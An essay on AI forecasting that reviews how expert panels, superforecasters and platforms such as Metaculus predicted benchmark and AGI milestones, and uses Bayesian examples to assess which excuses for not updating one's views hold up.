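Elon Musk's forecast for 2025 was that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." *2025 in AI predictions*, which reviews predictions for that year, grades it as mostly false but adds that it is difficult to evaluate because AI's abilities are uneven. A model may answer more questions about law, medicine and chemistry than anyone alive could and still fail at an office task that a new employee could do. Musk didn't say which of these abilities matters, so people can disagree about whether the same model proves him right.

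Musk's miss is harder to learn from than the misses in *AI 2027* because his forecast contains no quantity that would show how far behind schedule he was. He could give a new date without contradicting himself, since he had only said "probably". That would be a reasonable revision if he explained what had taken longer than he expected. To find out whether he usually does, one would have to compare each new date with what he said about the previous one.

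The same review includes two forecasts that were just as ambitious and much easier to grade. Aidan McLau gave a 60% probability that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of very hard math problems, during 2025. None did, but since he had allowed a 40% chance of this, the miss alone is weak evidence about his judgment. Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that HOC would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks proofs) as competently as he could, and HOC did not have one by then. His definition was unusually narrow, but it left him much less room than Musk had to argue about whether he had been wrong.

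## How did expert panels and forecasting platforms adjust when milestones came early?

Between 2021 and 2026, expert panels and forecasting platforms repeatedly underestimated how fast language models would improve on benchmarks. Some of them then raised their next benchmark forecasts by about the right amount. It is much harder to tell how the surprises affected their AGI dates, because organizers rarely ask the same people the same question twice. An individual forecaster like Kokotajlo can explain why he changed his dates, but when hundreds of people contribute to a forecast, organizers mostly publish the combined number, and readers have to guess why it changed.

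### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks on the forecasting platform Hypermind. For each benchmark, between 60 and 70 people competed for a $5,000 prize pool. They gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would reach by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU, which later appeared in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, and the other two tested computer vision.

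| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. On MATH, models had almost reached the 52% that the forecasters expected in 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast was aggressive when he first saw it in 2021, and said he would be pretty impressed by a system that solved more than half the problems. He also called the forecast a big update for him, so he had begun to expect faster progress before the results came in.

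The MATH miss was so large partly because of timing. Google published the winning result, from a model called Minerva, on June 30, 2022, the last day that counted. The best score before that was about 7%, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Even so, they had given far too little probability to a sudden jump.

Steinhardt concluded that most people, including himself, had underestimated progress, and he urged other researchers to publish forecasts. He published his own that July in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), which describes a one-hour exercise with his research group. They extended the trend on MATH, allowing for a slowdown, and got a score of 71% for June 2023. They got about the same figure by adding up the likely gains from better methods. Steinhardt noted that he had underestimated progress before and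 should perhaps adjust upward. He settled on 73%, partly because Metaculus forecasters expected 74%. For MMLU, he forecast 82%.

The results were 69.6% and 86.4%. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that these fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, so he had slightly overestimated the first score and underestimated the second. He thought the Metaculus crowd had done a little better.

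Hypermind's forecasters were far too low on MMLU for the second year running. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%. The model Chinchilla had the best overall score at the time, 67.5%. Another model, Minerva, scored 20 points higher than Chinchilla on science and math, which made up a third of the subjects, so a model with both sets of strengths would have scored about 74%, already above the forecast.

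Steinhardt also checked whether his reasoning had been correct. He had named most of the improvements that raised the MATH score, but had forgotten that new models would be trained on more data as well as being bigger. The check is useful because he had made only two forecasts, and a forecaster could get two right by luck.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, oversimplifies when it cites the contest as showing that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress. Steinhardt's evidence about experts in 2022 came from informal conversations. A year later he ranked the experts' formal forecasts above those of superforecasters, but only provisionally, because both groups' forecasts were for 2024. He considered himself and Metaculus well calibrated.

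Readers disagreed about what the 2022 results meant for AGI. One argued that people should expect human-level AI sooner, since progress had been faster than forecast. Another thought a few scores should not change anyone's view much, because an earlier analysis of Metaculus' AI forecasts had found weak signs that they overestimated progress. Steinhardt's two follow-ups discussed the benchmarks but not how the scores should affect forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

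### The tournament of 2022

A superforecaster is someone with a strong record in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments on short-run questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. Participants made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams and then revised them. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons.

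The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what happened in AI. The domain experts specialized in AI, and QuALITY is a reading comprehension test.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
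| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave Olympiad gold a probability close to Christiano's 8%. They gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so an observer who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts more about AI. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but that greatly overstates the evidence. All four outcomes came from the same general improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

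Some participants knew about the earlier misses, and Steinhardt quotes one who took his contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The superforecasters' first distribution for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, barely above what Minerva had already scored, apparently because they had overlooked that result. They raised their forecasts during the tournament, but not enough.

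On the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI and overestimated climate technology, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended current trends.

The tournament's designers had hoped that short-run accuracy would help show whose long-run views to trust, but they found almost no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes signposts will settle such disagreements, though it is a weak test. The accuracy scores combined AI with subjects like hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so they don't show whether the people who were best at forecasting AI held different views about it.

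The participants' long-run AI forecasts also depended heavily on wording. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that superforecasters gave about a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, when the institute defined it as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or change the economy just as profoundly. The later date should have raised the probability, so the definition and the way of asking evidently made a large difference. A change of a few years between two surveys therefore means little unless both use the same wording.

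### Five problems out of fifteen

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. Respondents disagree a lot, which the median forecasts don't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

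In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert "is substantially underestimating the progress" of the best systems.

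A reader pointed out that the test set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and a forecast of 14% amounts to about two. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so the improvement was smaller than the percentages suggest. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 points.

The result still counts against the forecast, because the Forecasting Research Institute's rules use the best score, which can no longer be below 33%. The repeated misses on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which the institute also cites, are stronger evidence of a general bias. A quarter of the superforecasters on the panel did not make this mistake and had predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030.

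### How far did the panel's longer forecasts move?

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives median AGI dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. It gives no earlier AGI medians, so readers can't compare them to check whether the panel changed its dates, as the title suggests. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

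The 2050 date is also conditional on this happening before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The overall probability therefore reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). The experts gave 2050 for a conditional probability of 50% and 2065 for 75%, so their unconditional median is roughly 2057.

The institute did repeat one question, about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose by 0.20, to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, to 7.89. About three quarters stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

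The programming score that the median expert had expected by the end of 2030 arrived almost five years early, and the experts' view of AI's impact rose by a fifth of a level. The two quantities are not directly comparable, so this isn't necessarily a small response. An expert who thinks programming puzzles reveal little about the economy should hardly change their view. Others may have changed theirs because of AI spending or their own use of the models, and the averages can't separate these reasons.

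The panel's forecasts of time horizons are easier to check for consistency. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, models would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert forecast 2030 for that milestone. The experts as a group therefore seem to have expected a marked slowdown. Before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the forecast for December had nearly come true by May.

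None of the Forecasting Research Institute's published results shows that panelists had said in advance how much a benchmark score should change their AGI dates. The institute came closer to this in an earlier project on risk, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One group put the chance at 20% and the other at 0.12%. Participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their beliefs about this risk.

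In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated risks under specified scenarios for AI progress. The same method would work for timelines. If panelists gave one AGI date assuming a 15% programming score and another assuming 35%, the institute could later check whether they revised their AGI dates as much as they had said they would.

### AI researchers, asked again

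The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when they expect high-level machine intelligence. Hadshar quotes the group's definition of this as the point when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The median forecast was about 2061 in the 2016 survey and about 2060 in 2022. It fell to 2047 in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and to 2042 in a later survey.

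The 13-year drop between the two editions is far larger than any change the institute's panel reported, but it doesn't show that any particular researcher changed their mind, because different people answer each time. The 2023 respondents may already have expected earlier dates than the 2022 group did. Still, a difference that large, so soon after ChatGPT, probably reflects some real change of opinion.

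The wording of the question also makes a large difference here. In 2023, researchers gave 2047 when AI Impacts asked about tasks but 2116 when it asked about occupations. That 69-year gap is more than five times the change between the two editions.

The 2016 respondents also forecast individual milestones. They expected AI to write good high school essays by about 2026, and GPT-4 was already getting A's on Caplan's economics midterms in 2023. But they expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a clothing store employee by about 2022, and that came late. A researcher who had expected both could reasonably conclude that language was easier than they had thought and robotics harder, and leave their date for machines that do everything unchanged.

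### Why Metaculus' date moved later

Metaculus has a long-running question about when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive. To qualify, one unified system has to pass four tests, and AI systems have achieved much of this separately.

| Test | What AI systems have done |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner contest's silver prize | GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 passed Jones and Bergen's versions |
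| Score at least 90% on a robust Winograd test, such as WinoGrande | T5 scored 91.3% in 2021, after fine-tuning |
| Beat 75% of students on the math section of the SAT, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | OpenAI reported that GPT-4 beat 89%, but did not disclose its training data |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Specialized programs did it with far more practice |

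The question stayed open because these separate results don't show one system meeting every condition. The Loebner contest is no longer held, and outsiders can't check how many SAT exams a company used in training. The video game condition also requires a deliberate experiment, which AI companies have little commercial reason to run. Forecasters therefore have to predict both when AI will be capable of all this and when someone will demonstrate it convincingly.

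In August 2025 the community's median forecast was April 2027, and in July 2026 it was August 2028. It had moved 16 months later in 11 months, while language models kept improving. Some of this shift would happen with any question that stays open, because forecasters who gave some probability to the past year have to move it to later dates when nothing happens. If they had kept thinking the event was 20 months away, as they did in August 2025, their median would have moved 11 months later. The other five months mean that they now expected a longer wait, perhaps because nobody had attempted the full set of tests.

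A similar problem affects the platform's question about the Mathematical Olympiad. Between February and October 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) moved from April 2026 to June 2026, even though OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard in the meantime. The median moved later because the winning models were not open-source and so did not meet the question's condition. Someone who looked only at the median might have thought that AI progress in mathematics had been slower than forecasters expected.

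Metaculus also has a harder question, about the first "general AI system". Hadshar records the medians on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, as 2028 for the weaker system and 2040 for this stronger one. In July 2026 the median for the weaker system was still 2028, but forecasters had moved the stronger one about eight years earlier, to October 2032. The unchanged date for the weaker system is therefore poor evidence that they had ignored the progress in between.

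## Which reasons for not changing one's view hold up?

When a model reached a signpost early, or a predicted date passed without the event, forecasters who kept their views mostly gave one of five reasons:

- The developers had trained the system on the test, or on tasks like it.
- The testers had used easier conditions than the author of the test had in mind.
- Passing was necessary for the larger claim but not enough to establish it.
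- The system that passed was not the kind the claim was about.
- The forecast was right but too early.

Each of these reasons is sometimes true. Forecasters misuse them when they count an AI's failure to reach a signpost as support for their view but give no weight to its success. This is a mistake in basic probability, because if failure makes a view more likely, success must make it less likely.

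### Why a test cannot support a view whichever way it comes out

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a critic is 70% sure that progress toward AGI has stalled. She gives a new model a 20% chance of passing a hard test, and says that a failure would make her 78% sure. Together, these numbers determine how sure she must be that progress has stalled if the model passes.

Imagine 1,000 situations like hers. Progress has stalled in 700 of them. The model fails in 800, and in 78% of those, or 624, progress has stalled. That leaves only 76 stalled cases among the 200 passes, so after a pass she should be 38% sure. Today's belief always equals the average of the possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities:

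0.70 = 0.80 × 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.38

If she says a pass would leave her 75% sure, her average confidence across the two outcomes, weighted by their likelihood, is about 77%, so she should already be that sure before anyone runs the test. A failure can raise her confidence only if a pass would lower it. In this example, a pass would lower her confidence by 32 points and a failure would raise it by 8, because she thinks a failure is four times as likely.

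She can still say that some kinds of pass would support her view. Suppose she thinks a quarter of possible passes would come from companies that trained on the answers, and that such a pass would make her 80% sure of her view, because a company making real progress would not need to do that. An honest pass must then lower her confidence to 24%, so that her average confidence after a pass stays at 38% (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.24 = 0.20 × 0.38). If she plans to excuse a larger share of passes in this way, an honest pass must lower her confidence further.

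Philip Tetlock's standard example of people breaking this rule is the end of the Soviet Union. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that American conservatives expected the Soviet system to stay as it was, while liberals feared that Ronald Reagan was pushing it back toward Stalinism. Neither side foresaw Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, but nearly everyone felt they had been right. Conservatives, for instance, said they had forced the Soviets to change. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", meaning people draw the same lesson whatever happens.

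### Stalled progress and program search

Two statements by the ARC Prize founders seem to break the rule by treating both failure and success on ARC as support for their view. In June 2024 Mike Knoop told Patel that the passing of time without a solution "adds strength to the argument that we've stalled out" and that beating ARC would take new ideas. When o3 did well on ARC that December, François Chollet called the result "a clear confirmation" that guided search over possible programs is a powerful method.

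The statements are consistent if the view is both that progress has stalled and that whatever solves ARC will put together a new program while it works on each puzzle (program search), instead of retrieving an answer from a bigger memory. Months without a solution are evidence of a stall, but they are little evidence for or against program search. A solution is evidence against a stall, and it also supports program search if the winning system worked that way.

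The claim that progress had stalled lost a lot of support. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone was 70% sure of it, and thought a solution had a 1% chance of appearing in any given month if progress had stalled and a 5% chance if it hadn't. A month without a solution would raise their confidence by just under one percentage point. A solution would lower it to 32%, and it would then take about 39 months without one to bring it back to 70%. o3's score came after six months. ARC Prize reported another sign of progress at the same time: a large ensemble of cheap contest entries could score 81% on the private tasks.

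Chollet's claim about program search gained some support, but "clear confirmation" was too strong. o3 reasoned at length about each puzzle, which fits the general idea that work done during the task matters. But Chollet was guessing when he said it searched through many candidate programs. Suppose he had been 60% confident in program search, and would go to 90% if o3 used it and 30% if o3 turned out to be one model writing one long chain of thought. If he thought these equally likely, his confidence should have stayed at 60%. He needed to know how o3 worked before he could count o3's result as evidence for his own method.

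### "It was trained on the test"

Overlap between a test and a system's training data is a sound reason for not changing one's view if the test is meant to show how the system handles something new and the overlap is large enough to explain the score. Researchers can check by writing new questions of the same difficulty and seeing whether the score falls. Trying both sets on people helps confirm that they are equally hard, since a model will also do worse if the new questions are harder.

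Patel described a check of this kind in the June 2024 interview. The company Scale had written new problems to match GSM8K, a set of school math questions. Some models, including Mistral's, were badly overfitted to the old questions, while Claude and GPT models did as well on the new ones. On this test, the defense was therefore strong for Mistral's scores but weak for those of Claude and GPT models.

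Chollet made a broader version of the defense, which Scale's check could not settle. He called GSM8K a memorization benchmark because a model could remember the general recipe for a type of problem and put in the new numbers. Testing that requires problems of a new type, and he suggested that people make their own puzzles, as original as possible but very obvious to a person.

Almost any problem resembles something in a model's training data, so anyone who uses the broader version should say beforehand how different a new problem has to be. Gary Marcus did not do this when he dismissed the image bet. His case was weak anyway, because GPT-4o had also drawn a new scene of similar difficulty.

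### "The conditions were too easy"

Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor have a strong version of this defense, because the rules of their 2002 bet require two-hour interviews. The extra time could easily matter, since a judge with two hours can return to a subject and compare the answers. The obvious way to check is to run the test under the original rules. Until someone pays for that, experimenters can tighten one condition at a time and see how quickly the scores fall.

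The defense is weak when a result under stricter conditions already exists. Some people dismissed o3's ARC score because the larger run was so expensive, but ARC Prize ruled that the smaller run, which scored 75.7%, was within the $10,000 limit it had set for its public leaderboard. A critic who objects to the cost can reasonably refuse to count the extra 12 points from the larger run, but still has to explain a jump from 5% to about 76%. Similarly, a critic who rejects the harness behind GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 still has to explain the 62.7% it scored with the standard harness.

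### "Passing was necessary, but not sufficient"

Yann LeCun and his colleagues can fairly say this about GAIA, because they presented success on the benchmark as a requirement for AGI, not as proof of AGI. Chollet could say the same about ARC in December 2024. He wrote that ARC Prize had repeated "dozens of times this year" that ARC was not an acid test for AGI, and his June interview with Patel supports that claim.

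Even if reaching a signpost is "not sufficient" for AGI, it is still a reason to change one's view a little. How much depends on how likely the forecaster thought it was that a system that was not AGI would reach it. Forecasters can make the "not sufficient" defense easier to check by naming the other requirements for AGI in advance.

The defense was weakest when Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern used it for the Winograd schemas. They joined in the judgment that success on the schemas was "not even progress" toward the larger problem, which means that passing counts as no evidence of progress. They could have made the more limited claim that the schemas tested only part of common sense.

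### "That is not the kind of system I meant"

A forecaster can sometimes test whether a new part of a system deserves credit for a result by removing it and measuring how the system performs. According to Chollet, Jack Cole's ARC program would have scored almost nothing without its brief retraining on each puzzle, so it is fair to credit that step rather than the bare language model. Outsiders can rarely run this test on commercial models because companies don't reveal how they built them.

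When that test is impossible, the best evidence is what the forecaster wrote earlier. Marcus has a strong case, because his 2022 promise about GPT-10 applied only to a bigger version of GPT-3. Subbarao Kambhampati's group has a weaker case, because it introduced "large reasoning models" as a separate category in the same paper that reported o1's high score.

Even if a forecaster is right that the system is of a new kind, the original claim now covers fewer systems. If developers have mostly moved on to the new kind, the claim that the old kind can't plan may be true but of little use for predicting what AI will do next. The forecaster then needs to say what the new kind will be unable to do.

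### "Right, but early"

*AI 2027* has a stronger claim to this defense than most forecasts, because it gave amounts and dates from which anyone could calculate the delay. Elon Musk's forecast for 2025 contained nothing to measure, so a reader cannot tell how early it was.

One miss is usually weak evidence that a forecaster's probabilities are wrong, but several in a row are much stronger evidence. If a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving within two years, it doesn't arrive, and the same thing happens with two more such forecasts, the chance of all three misses was 0.4³, or about 6%, if the probabilities were right each time.

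Some of Tetlock's experts used a long-range version of the same defense, saying that his questions covered too short a period to show the trends they had identified. Collins points out that these experts disagreed about ideology, so only a few of them could be right about the long run. Similarly, people who think language models will reach AGI slightly later than forecast and people who think the models will hit a wall slightly later than forecast can't both be right.

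### How far Tetlock's experts moved

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock typically gave experts three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. To study how they changed their minds, he asked how confident they were in their own understanding of the situation, and how likely each outcome was if that understanding was correct and if a rival view was correct. Once the outcome was known, he asked for their confidence again. Their earlier answers implied how much it should have changed.

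When they were wrong, foxes changed their view by 59% of the required amount and hedgehogs by 19%. When they were right, according to CXO Advisory, foxes changed theirs by 60% and hedgehogs by 80%. So foxes were too cautious in both cases, while hedgehogs changed their view much more after a success than after a failure. The table applies these percentages to the critic who began at 70%.

| | Belief after a failed test (80% likely) | Belief after a pass (20% likely) | Weighted average |
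|---|---|---|---|
| Full update | 78% | 38% | 70% |
| Typical fox | 75% | 51% | 70% |
| Typical hedgehog | 76% | 64% | 74% |

A critic who responds as the typical hedgehog did will, on average, become more confident just because people keep running tests. A fox's confidence stays the same on average, though a fox still learns too slowly.

The experts also tended to give odds as if their own view were certain to be right. The critic's figures imply an 11% chance of a pass if progress has stalled and a 41% chance if it hasn't. Her overall forecast should be 20%, to allow for the chance that she is wrong about the stall, but an expert with this habit would forecast 11%.

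CXO Advisory lists four defenses that the experts gave for failed forecasts besides bad timing, near misses and bad luck: the test of the forecast was flawed, an unlikely outside shock had intervened, the future is hopelessly unpredictable, or it was the right mistake to make. Experts who had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian claimed a near miss, because the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. Experts who relied heavily on such defenses mostly kept their confidence in their views, while those who didn't use them tended to become less confident. Tetlock did not assume that the defenses were false. He tried giving partial credit for near misses, but only implausibly large amounts closed the gap in accuracy between hedgehogs and foxes.

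These percentages don't apply directly to people who forecast AI. Most AI critics never gave the probabilities needed to calculate how much they should have changed their views. Tetlock's experts were also filling in a survey with little at stake, whereas Chollet and Marcus made their statements in public, which may make people either more careful or more stubborn. Complaints about a flawed test are probably justified more often in AI, because a company can train its model on the benchmark a forecaster has picked, and a government has no similar way to practice for a particular election.

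The check for double standards does carry over. Tetlock found that experts demanded more from evidence against their views than from evidence for them. High standards are reasonable, but CXO Advisory reports that hedgehogs responded less than foxes to the quality of contrary evidence. A critic who is really worried about contamination should change their view much more after a test with unpublished questions than after one with public questions. The same critic should also ask whether a model that failed had received a bad prompt, and an enthusiast who blames bad prompts for failures should ask about contamination when a model passes.

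### Is it fair to hold people to what they said before?

There is a good case for leniency toward critics who decide, after a test they named is passed, that it was shallow. People often find out what a test measures only when something solves it, because no one can list every way of passing in advance. Chollet ran the first ARC contest in 2020 partly to see whether people could find a shortcut, and he said in 2024 that an easy way to hack the benchmark would show that it was flawed. On this account, these critics have learned something from the pass, and may be the people best placed to notice it. If critics lose face whenever a test they named turns out to be poor, the sensible ones could also stop naming tests, and the public would hear more from people who never commit themselves to anything.

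However, warning about shortcuts beforehand weakens the support a critic gets from models that fail, and mentioning them only afterwards avoids this. Suppose the critic in the example had said at the start that shortcuts gave a model a 30% chance of passing even if progress had stalled, instead of 11%. A pass would then have lowered her belief that progress had stalled only to 63%, not 38%, but a failure would have raised it only to 74%, not 78%.

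It seems fair for a critic who learns from a pass that a test was shallow to give the pass less weight, provided they also give less weight to earlier failures on the test. If Winograd schemas are a poor measure of common sense, then programs' earlier failures on them were weaker evidence that machines lacked it.

These questions are easier to settle before the result is known. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock et al.) proposes that rival schools of thought negotiate "Bayesian reputational bets", agreeing in advance how far each outcome should shift opinion. Scorecards would then reward the schools that honor their bets. Negotiating with a rival has an advantage over writing a condition alone, because the rival has good reason to ask about shortcuts, time limits and kinds of system before anyone knows which side the answers will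 favor.
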